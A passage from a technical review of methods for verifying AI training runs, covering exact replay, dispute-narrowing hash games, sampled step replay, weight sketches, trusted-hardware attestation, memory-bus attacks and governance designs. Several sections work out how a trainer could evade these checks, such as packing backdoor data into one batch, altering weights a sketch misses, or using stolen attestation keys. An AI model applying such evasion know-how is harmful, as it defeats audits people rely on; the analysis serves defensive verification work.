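Exact replay also requires identical random numbers. Given the same seed, PyTorch's generator produced the same list on five GPU models only up to a length of 40,960. The researchers had to generate longer lists in pieces of that length.

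A dishonest trainer could falsify the log. The paper considers a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU, finds the few results that the two chips round differently, and logs the combination of rounding directions that leads to the model they like best. This gives the trainer little added control, because switching GPUs moved the final weights by a distance of only about 1, while changing the order of the data, which a trainer may already be free to choose, moved them by 133. The correction rule allows more manipulation. As the paper defines it, the auditor copies any logged direction that contradicts its own, even when its own result is nowhere near a rounding boundary, so a trainer could shift many results by one unit in the last place. An auditor can prevent this by checking how close its own result is to the boundary, or by treating more than a few dozen corrections per step as suspicious.

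### Finding the first step that differs

If the auditor's final weights don't match the trainer's, a judge who can't repeat the whole run has to decide which is wrong. To narrow the dispute to one short interval, Srivastava and colleagues adapted a game that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains.

Both parties hash their weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. Take a run with eight checkpoints in which the trainer cheated just before the sixth:

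1. The two roots differ, so the parties compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. They match, so the first difference is in the second half.
2. They compare the hashes for checkpoints 5 and 6 together, which differ.
3. They compare the hashes for checkpoint 5 alone, which match. The dispute is therefore about the interval from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6.

The judge obtains the weights of checkpoint 5, confirms they match the hash both parties agree on, and repeats only that interval. Each comparison halves the range, so a run of a million steps with a hash after every step needs about 20 comparisons. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash in time loses.

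The search finds even a single bad step and protects an honest trainer from a false accusation. The guarantee holds if at least one of the auditors is honest. But someone must first repeat the entire run, so auditing a run that cost $100 million would cost at least another $100 million. The auditor also sees the weights and data. The method was much faster than a cryptographic proof. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, while training and auditing a step with this method took 6 seconds. All the experiments used one GPU per party, with distributed training left for future work.

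### Verde

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on computers belonging to many strangers, developed a similar scheme. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest, but if all of them return the same false answer, the scheme does not detect it.

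Hashing the weights and optimiser averages of an 8-billion-weight model took about 15 seconds, too long to do after every step, so Verde has each provider save a limited number of checkpoints instead, say 100, and send all their hashes at once. When the referee has found the first pair that differs, both providers re-run the steps between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving 100 new checkpoints along the way. Repeating this narrows the search from a million steps to 10,000, then to 100, then to one. Each provider repeats 10,100 steps, about 1 per cent of the run. For the 8-billion-weight model, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes and the share of steps repeated rises to just over 5 per cent.

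The search then continues inside the disputed step. The providers list every operation in the step, including the backward pass and the optimiser's update, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation. The referee recomputes the operation only if they agree on the input but disagree on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

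To get identical bits, Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of every addition. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the chip compute different entries in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. No provider needs a rounding log. The paper criticises the earlier method because chip differences might occasionally be too large for the extra digits to absorb. (It also gives the GPT-2 model in those tests 1.5 billion weights, where the original paper says 117 million.)

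The extra time depended on the model and the chip. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, with 66 million weights, took 312 per cent longer on the A100 and 258 per cent longer on the T4. When a GPU can't split up the sums, small matrices leave much of it idle. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model with LoRA took 126 per cent longer on a larger A100.

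These comparisons all use 32-bit training, with and without RepOps. Developers of large models mostly train in 16-bit formats, where an A100's rated speed is about 16 times higher than in 32-bit, so RepOps would slow them down much more. RepOps also worked on only one GPU at a time.

### What determinism costs

The overhead of exact replay depends on which runs have to match. If the verifier uses the same chip model and software as the developer, only repeated runs on that chip model need to agree. The main difficulty in this case is attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the deterministic setting of FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, slows attention's backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent. Most other operations already add numbers in a fixed order during large-scale training, or can do so with little overhead.

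The slowdown occurs because many processors on the chip each compute a share of the same gradient and have to wait their turn to add it. DASH reduces the waiting by changing the order of the work. With four processors and four blocks of data, the first processor takes the blocks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the second in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on, so no two processors need to add to the same block at the same time. This made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast, and a complete layer block about 5 per cent faster on average.

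Qiang and colleagues compare DASH with the older deterministic version, so these figures don't show how much slower DASH still is than ordinary training. A rough calculation suggests the loss is modest even without DASH. If attention's backward pass takes a tenth of each training step, cutting its speed by 37.9 per cent lengthens the step by about 6 per cent. The researchers, some of them at ByteDance, write that industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training anyway, because it makes faults easier to find.

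Making results match across different machines or layouts slows training far more. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run meant to be fully auditable, reports that its reproducible 16-bit software ran at 3.3 per cent of the chips' rated speed, about a tenth of the speed of optimised software. Hashing the model's state added about 6 seconds to each step, a delay the project hopes to nearly eliminate by computing the hashes on the GPU. Unlike RepOps, the OPEN-1B software also fixes the order in which separate machines combine their gradients.

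| System | Arithmetic | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | 64-bit, rounded to 32 | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time |
| RepOps | 32-bit | 1.67 times the training time (1 billion weights, A100) |
| FlashAttention-3, deterministic | 16-bit | Backward pass of attention up to 37.9 per cent slower |
| *OPEN-1B* | 16-bit | About a tenth of optimised speed |

Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, a replacement for Nvidia's standard multiplications whose outputs matched across three generations of chips in every test. It covers running a model but not training it. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses how to get identical results from training in a 4-bit format across different platforms and ways of dividing the work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that software for making a language model's answers repeatable at first reduced the model's speed by about 61.5 per cent. A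 second team cut this slowdown to about 34 per cent and extended the method to reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier that can't repeat the whole run can repeat a random sample of steps. The prover must commit to its training record before the sample is drawn, because a prover who knew the sample in advance would behave honestly only in those steps. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider publishes Merkle roots of its saved states after training, and a committee then draws the intervals to replay. *ReplayAudit* (2026) follows the same order and lists VeriML (2021) among the earlier systems that did so. It adds a sampling method that groups the steps by measurements logged during training and samples from each group.

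Suppose that the verifier replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent and that replay always exposes a bad one. A single bad step escapes with a probability of 0.99. If k steps are bad, the probability of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^k

| Bad steps | Chance of detection when replaying 1% | Share to replay for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 60% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.8% |
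| 250 | 92% | 1.8% |
| 460 | 99% | 1.0% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. Since 460 bad steps are less than 0.05 per cent of a million-step run, sampling is very good at catching anyone who fakes or skips a noticeable part of the training, but it usually misses small additions. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, one step has room for about 30 novels, and a developer who trained on them in that step alone would escape detection 99 times out of 100.

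A cheat can also choose how to distribute its bad steps. Suppose that planting a backdoor takes 250 documents. If the cheat spreads them over 250 steps, the chance of detection is 92 per cent. If it puts them all in one batch, the chance falls to 1 per cent, though training on them all at once might make the backdoor weaker.

### Training Witnesses

In the schemes so far, the verifier or an auditor must obtain the weights and data of the steps it replays. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the trainer's machine. They wanted machine-learning researchers to be able to prove what they had trained on without readers having to repeat expensive runs. A recording program runs alongside the training software and produces a certificate that anyone can check.

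Before training, the user declares the training step, and the system saves it in compiled form. This fixes what one step does and lets the program measure its size, so that the trainer can't hide a dataset inside the code. For every step, the program then does the following:

1. It records a sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser's averages and hashes of the batch.
2. After the training step, it records the sketch and the hash of the new state.
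3. It computes a random-looking number from the records so far. If the number falls in the lowest 1 per cent, it challenges the step.
4. In a challenge, it restores the earlier state and repeats the declared step. It compares the sketch of the new weights, all of the optimiser's averages and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and then replaces the signing key.

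The trainer learns whether a step will be challenged only after the step's results are on record. The chain of hashes prevents the trainer from deleting or editing a record later, and since each key signs only once, the trainer can't sign a different version. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the program adds a full hash of it to the chain.

The program records an ordinary hash of the whole batch and a rolling hash of every passage of a set length. The rolling hash lets a verifier check whether a given passage was in the training data, and the program can update it with little computation as it moves along the text. If the tokens were the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and the passages three tokens long, the first hash might be 314. To get the next, the program removes the 300, multiplies the remaining 14 by 10 and adds the new digit, which gives 141. (The real hash uses a large prime to keep the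 numbers short.) The verifier can show that a passage was used or that it wasn't, but only for exact matches, so a developer could defeat the search by changing one word in every passage.

The replay runs on the same chips as the training, so the system needs determinism only on those chips, which is less demanding than determinism across different chips. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, on one or two GPUs. With the largest model divided between two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as it did without the system. In that setup, the program can copy data while the chips wait for each other. A verifier can check the certificate on one processor core as it arrives, without storing all of it.

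The researchers also compared their system with the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, which can confirm that a model saw the declared data but misses undeclared additions. They replaced, added or removed training sequences in steps spread randomly across the run. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps caught these changes about as often as the formula predicts, and almost always when enough data was changed for known poisoning attacks. They didn't test a cheat who concentrates the changes in a few steps. Under the formula, someone who alters only five steps has about a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so the small additions that were a problem for Choi and colleagues can still go undetected.

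Liu and Sharma consider a trainer who repeats a dishonest run until no challenge falls on a bad step. The verifier is supposed to accept only one attempt for each registered run. They add that evading detection this way would take 100 full training runs on average, but that is true only if about 460 steps are bad. With 250 bad steps, it would take about 12 runs, and with five, the first attempt would probably succeed.

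### What the sketch adds

Replaying sampled steps doesn't check what happens between steps. A trainer could compute each recorded step honestly but replace the weights before the next one begins. To rule this out, a verifier must check that each step starts with the same weights the previous step ended with. Full hashes of the weights would allow this check, but computing them after every step is slow, as the figures from Verde and *OPEN-1B* show. A sketch summarizes the weights with less computation.

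The program makes a sketch of each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed thin matrix. For example, multiplying a row of three weights, (2, −1, 3), by the column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) gives the sketch (2 − 2 + 6)/3 = 2. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, but changing two can leave it the same, since (4, −2, 3) also gives (4 − 4 + 6)/3 = 2. In general, if the thin matrix has l columns, a change that leaves a row's sketch the same must affect at least l + 1 weights in that row.

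The verifier compares sketches at every step, not just at 1 per cent of them. In the experiments, this comparison detected randomly replaced weights almost every time. The verifier can also apply the same thin matrix to a released model and look for the result in the certificate, which ties the model to the recorded run. But the sketch doesn't improve the odds of catching a step that trained on hidden data, so the figures in the table don't change. Such a step produces a correct sketch of the wrong weights, and the next step starts from those weights, so no mismatch appears until the program replays the step that used hidden data.

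They hold only if a replay exposes every bad step. With an optimiser such as AdamW, training on different data changes the running averages, and the program compares all of these. It compares the weights themselves only through the sketch and one random sample. A trainer might therefore leave the averages alone and alter some weights in a way that the sketch misses. Suppose that each row has 4,096 weights and the sketch has 41 columns, so that a hidden change has to affect at least 42 weights in a row. If the trainer alters 42 in every row, the sampled weight is among them with a probability of about 1 per cent, and the program challenges only 1 per cent of steps:

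0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

With 460 such steps, the chance of detection is less than 5 per cent, not 99 per cent. In the worst case the theorem allows, the trainer alters a single row. For a model with 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detecting this over 460 steps is about one in ten million. Comparing every weight during a challenge, as the program already does with the optimiser's averages, would close this gap.

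Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a 100-million-weight model that would alter its answers to some chosen texts but not its other answers or its sketch. Every change they plotted was large enough to detect from the sketch, and suppressing the sketch error made the attack less effective. This is encouraging, but they tried only one method of attack on a small model, and the result depends on rounding differences being small. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the experiments count two sketches as different only if they disagree by more than about one part in 100,000, which reintroduces a small tolerance. During a challenge, the program also recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, which doesn't always restore the original bits in floating-point arithmetic.

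### A program on the trainer's own machine

The certificate depends entirely on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. A trainer that extracted the program's signing keys could forge a complete set of records, including matching sketches and successful challenges for steps it never ran, and the certificate would look valid to a verifier.

In the practical version, the program runs in a small virtual machine whose code is obfuscated, with the keys scattered through it, a technique called white-box cryptography. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code or modify it without breaking the certificate. The protection around the program is weaker still, because some of its functions share a Python environment with the trainer's own code, and they describe the safeguards there as a best effort.

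They gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, with instructions to reverse-engineer it and forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They had no professional security audit, and one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a team of specialists could do in a few months. White-box cryptography also has a poor record. The paper cites a 2003 design, and cryptographers had extracted its key by 2004. The obfuscation may be enough for a research leaderboard, where cheating gains only a better ranking, but a government could hardly rely on it against a large developer or another state.

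The formal proof instead assumes that a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) runs the recording program. A zkVM executes a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it did so correctly, so the trainer would gain nothing by reverse-engineering the program. The paper gives no timings for this version. The amount of computation needed depends on how much the zkVM has to prove. If it proves the replayed steps themselves, at the roughly 27,000-fold overhead estimated for zkDL, then proving 1 per cent of the steps would take about 270 times as much computation as the training. If it proves only the hashing and signing, the overhead would be much lower, but the verifier would have to trust the numbers that the trainer's GPUs supply to the zkVM.

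AFTUNE (2026), which *ReplayAudit* lists among related schemes, uses a trusted execution environment for its sampled checks. Its users must trust the hardware that protects the checking program, but they don't have to assume that the trainer can't read obfuscated code.

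## Attestation by trusted hardware (2023–2026)

Liu and Sharma had to obfuscate their recording program because it ran on the trainer's own computer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) solves this problem in hardware by preventing the computer's owner from reading or altering the program's memory or extracting the key that signs statements about the program. The program can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so this method needs far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof.

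Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect one program in a small area of memory called an enclave. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which has room for large models. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. People in the field often call both kinds of TEE enclaves.

### From start-up to signature

The evidence begins with the start-up of the protected machine. In a measured start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and mixes the hash into a protected register. With firmware F, an operating system K and a program P, the register takes these values:

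- r₁ = H(0, H(F))
- r₂ = H(r₁, H(K))
- r₃ = H(r₂, H(P))

Software can add to the register but can't reset it, so a tampered operating system can't erase the record of its own loading. Remote attestation turns such measurements into a signed statement for an outsider. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe how Intel TDX does this:

1. The host's software, which the verifier doesn't trust, requests a protected virtual machine. Intel's TDX module hashes the machine's contents as it creates it.
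2. The program inside adds a short value of its own, such as the hash of a result, or a random number from the verifier that shows the statement is fresh.
3. The processor puts all of this in a report, together with a hash of the TDX module, and adds an authentication code so that nobody can alter the report unnoticed.
4. A separate Intel enclave checks the code and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
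5. The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

The last step works only if the verifier knows which hashes to expect. Usually someone publishes the source code with build instructions, so that others can compile it and obtain the same hash. Someone also has to read the code, because a chip would produce an equally valid signature for a program that printed "95 per cent" whatever the model did.

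### An audit that releases only the score

In the zero-knowledge protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer kept its weights secret but saw the auditor's questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to protect both:

1. The enclave starts from a published image and creates a public key and a matching secret key. It publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
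2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the grading code.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the code under test away from the rest of the system.
4. It releases a single score, with an attestation that binds the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and grading code. This goes into a public log.
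5. The enclave shuts down.

When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave checks that the model's weights match the hash in the log and signs each answer, so users can detect a swapped model.

A hostile auditor could write grading code that hides part of the weights in the score, but a three-digit score carries only about 10 bits, and the weights in this experiment came to about 32 billion bits.

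Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, rounding the weights to 4 bits because memory was limited. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
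| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's prices, running the model in the enclave cost 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it needed a larger rented machine, which doubled the price. Most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model without a GPU.

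The GPU version had unrounded weights, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy. The protocol includes an optional step in which an enclave rounds the full model and signs the hashes of both versions. This proves that the rounded copy came from the full model, but the score still applies only to the rounded copy.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Nvidia's H100, which shipped in 2023, was the first GPU with a TEE of its own. It works together with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, studied eight of the newer B200 chips in one server. In confidential mode, the hardware encrypts three kinds of traffic:

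- data between the main processor and the GPUs
- the commands that tell each GPU what to do
- data between GPUs, over Nvidia's NVLink connections

The verifier receives one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the GPU's firmware and confidential mode. The GPU's attestation does not list the calculations the GPU performed, so the verifier infers them from the virtual machine's program, which issues the GPU's commands.

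Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one popular serving program, a step that produces one token for each of eight users needs about 185 commands:

185 × 12 µs = 2.2 ms

As expected, the measured time rose, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

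Slow transfers explain an earlier, less favourable result. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch between several language models, which meant sending each model over the encrypted link whenever it was needed.

Training on several GPUs adds another delay because the chips must combine their gradients. They usually pass pieces around a ring, which takes 2(n − 1) rounds for n chips, or 6 rounds for four. In every round, each chip encrypts what it sends, and decrypts and checks what it receives. Lee, Wang and colleagues found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) that this could dominate the training time, particularly when the software sent many small messages. The table lists the measurements.

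| Source | Task | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Inference on one H100, switching models | Throughput 45–70% higher without it |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on up to eight B200s, tuned | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, 16-bit | Steps 11–13% longer |
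| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, 8-bit | Steps 24% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | Training on four GPUs, default settings | 8.7 times as long on average, 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL |
| Lee and colleagues | The same for GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03 times as long |

The two training studies divided the work between chips differently, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in low figures, though they also report the high ones. Even with short answers, the tuned eight-chip system lost 14 per cent.

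### Beyond one server

The largest training runs use thousands of servers, and confidential mode blocks the fast route between them, in which a network card reads GPU memory directly. On the B200 system, the data have to go through the main processor instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate. One of their test models had 41 billion weights, so its gradients take up 82 GB at 2 bytes each. To combine gradients across many servers, each server has to send about twice that amount, 164 GB. The encrypted links carry about 10 GB a second per GPU, or 80 GB a second for eight:

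164 GB ÷ 80 GB/s ≈ 2 s

A protected training step on one server took 15.8 seconds, so the delay looks tolerable for this model, although incoming data and network encryption would add to it. A model too large for one server must also send data between servers during each step, which would probably slow the step more. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to protected machines, could make the direct route available again, but the tested system didn't support it.

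The verifier's work would also grow. A run on 10,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would need attestations from 1,250 virtual machines. The verifier would have to check that each machine ran the right program and accepted data only from the others, because a single unprotected machine could feed false gradients into the run.

### Attesting training and data

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended attestation beyond test scores. Their system runs on Intel TDX with an H100 and can attest dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. For each operation, it signs hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. If the hash of the model produced by training matches the hash of the model used in an evaluation, the two attestations form a chain.

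Training data are often too large for protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. Someone could alter them on the disk in the meantime. The system therefore hashes each record when the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores the order. If three records had the hashes 5, 8 and 3, their sum would be 16 in any order, and changing a record would almost certainly change the sum. (The real function uses numbers so large that nobody can find a different set with the same result.)

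Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, compared with running the same work in a TEE without property attestation. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking models and data through every stage of development, cites an overhead of less than 10 per cent for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 in a TEE on the main processor. A zero-knowledge proof of training supports nearly the same claim but requires far more computation. Like that proof, the signed hashes don't show where the data came from before the first attested step.

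Attestations also describe the program as it started, not everything that happened afterwards. If a flaw in a machine-learning library lets an attacker replace the weights after the enclave has hashed them, the attestation still looks correct. A second paper by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), adds a monitor that checks which part of the running program writes to memory or redirects the computation. A forbidden action changes a flag from 1 to 0, and the signed statement includes the flag. Requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The evaluation doesn't include a large language model or a training run.

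### Pilots and products

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used an H100 on Microsoft's cloud, with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset standing in for the real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time went into writing the evaluation and getting both sides to approve it. The participants could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

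A pilot with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, the AI auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used unpublished prompts and never saw the model's weights. Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the responses.

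This demonstration was stronger than the first, but it used one of Google's smaller models. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on Google not to tamper physically with its machines. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

Confidential computing is already a commercial product, used mainly to protect a customer's data from the cloud company. Google Cloud rents out protected machines with H100s (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and two Google employees present its latest additions in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). These services show that the hardware works in daily use, but not that any developer has attested the training of a leading model.

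Independent reviews of such services can also leave out the trusted hardware platform, the part that matters most for attestation. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute, a protected service for running models, but did not review the AMD-based confidential computing platform under it.

### Trusting one manufacturer

A chip maker that wanted to cheat, or whose government forced it to, could certify a false signing key, and outsiders could not distinguish the resulting statements from real ones. Schnabl and colleagues reply that the parties can repeat an audit on chips from several manufacturers and let each verifier decide which to believe.

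This makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose an audit uses three types of chip, each with a 5 per cent chance of being broken. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are broken is about 0.01 per cent, so a score that all three confirm is very hard to fake. But the chance that at least one is broken, which would leak the weights, is about 14 per cent. The failures may not be independent, since one of the attacks below affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia together.

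Supply chains pose a similar problem, because even an honest manufacturer may not know whether a factory added something to the design. Baker and colleagues list the tools that verifiers would still need, including a way to compare a scanned chip with its published design, and openly published circuits for secure start-up and confidential computing. Chips already in use may need to be replaced.

### Leaks and faults that software can exploit

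Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists security problems with TEEs, including two attacks from 2023, Downfall against Intel's SGX and CacheWarp against AMD's SEV-SNP. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel (an unintended source of information), in this case by observing encrypted memory. In 2025, Google reported a weakness in how AMD processors checked the signatures on their own low-level updates.

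Manufacturers can correct many such faults with updates. The signed attestation report identifies the firmware, so a verifier can refuse machines with known weaknesses. Nvidia also disables precise timers in confidential mode, which causes programmers some inconvenience. Larger systems may leak information in new ways, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.

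### Attacks on the memory bus

The most serious recent attacks require physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attack worked on fully updated machines. Two other attacks on TEEs, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

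Memory encryption was supposed to make such observation useless. According to SC Media, the weakness is that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted pattern. Repeated patterns reveal information. The researchers recovered secret keys, including some that sign attestations. SecurityWeek adds that an attacker could use these keys to run AI workloads without protection and also defeat Nvidia's attestation.

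For claims about models, a stolen signing key is worse than a leaked secret because its holder could sign any score for any model and pass all the verifier's checks. A dated public log prevents the holder from backdating false results, but it doesn't show when the key was stolen. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can use a key from one machine in a private laboratory and doesn't need to break into the data centre named in the claim. Verifiers can reduce this risk by accepting only listed processors in known, guarded buildings.

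SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Both papers by Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly leave physical attacks out of scope. *Attestable Audits*, published a few months before TEE.fail, relies on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access. TEE.fail did not target the Nitro system used in the paper's experiment, but it broke the Intel and AMD platforms that the paper suggests as alternatives.

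The practical defence is to keep people away from the machines. A neutral cloud company can do this with guards, cameras and records of who enters, but a developer that owns the data centre has to convince the verifier that its own staff did not open a server.

### Who can rely on trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is usually enough between a company and its customer. A hospital that sends patient records to a model on a rented server wants protection from careless staff, other tenants and hackers. The cloud company could attack its own machines, but it would be risking its business to get one customer's data. The same reasoning applies to a developer and an auditor who use a neutral cloud, at least for ordinary commercial claims, provided that someone both sides trust has examined the code.

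A regulator should be more careful with a developer that attests to training in its own data centre. A false statement about a leading model could be worth billions, and the equipment for the attack costs less than a laptop. Attestation still helps, because the developer would have to commit fraud and involve skilled employees, who might report it. But the regulator also needs to control physical access, through seals and inspections or by moving the audit elsewhere.

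Attestation by current chips is not enough between rival states. Each state controls the buildings that hold its machines and can afford far better equipment than the researchers had. At least one of them would probably also depend on chips from a manufacturer under the other's influence. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually allow the most precise checks, but they expect that determined states could get around these features until the hardware improves substantially. Both sides would also need a way to inspect the hardware.

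## Designs for frontier-scale runs and their use in governance (2025–2026)

Attested chips, exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs check work that a developer has declared, but they would not reveal a training run that the developer kept secret. Each one also either requires too much computation for the largest models or relies on something that a rival state might not trust. Since 2025, researchers have designed systems that combine several methods. The developer commits to its records during training, the verifier checks a random sample of them, and separate devices record the data sent between machines.

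### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks, two for declared work and two for undeclared work:

- Confirm that models and their outputs came from the computations the developer claims.
- Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, for instance by testing them.
- Account for how the known data centres used their chips.
- Confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

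The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so small projects would escape inspection. It has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of what they run | Gives the most detailed view | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
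| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Works with existing chips | Needs new sensors and separate trusted clusters |
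| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence work | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | One state may be able to act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

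Each layer is meant to catch violations that the others miss. If three layers each independently missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

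*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements states could verify with existing technology. It finds that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. It judges that they could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, including any limit on training, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and could use for confidential checks.

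### Commitments, taps and samples in one design

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, set out a design for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's 2024 language models. They put the cost of such a run at about $100 million. They quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and argue that this applies to proofs of the whole computation, not to every possible design. Theirs works as follows:

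1. Before training, the developer writes a detailed specification of one training step. It covers the architecture, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimiser, the messages between chips and the seed for the data order.
2. The developer publishes a single hash that commits to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays private.
3. In every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tables of numbers in each layer and add them to a public chain of hashes. The six are the layer's input and output and four tables from the attention calculation.
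4. Taps on the cables between servers hash the messages that pass through.
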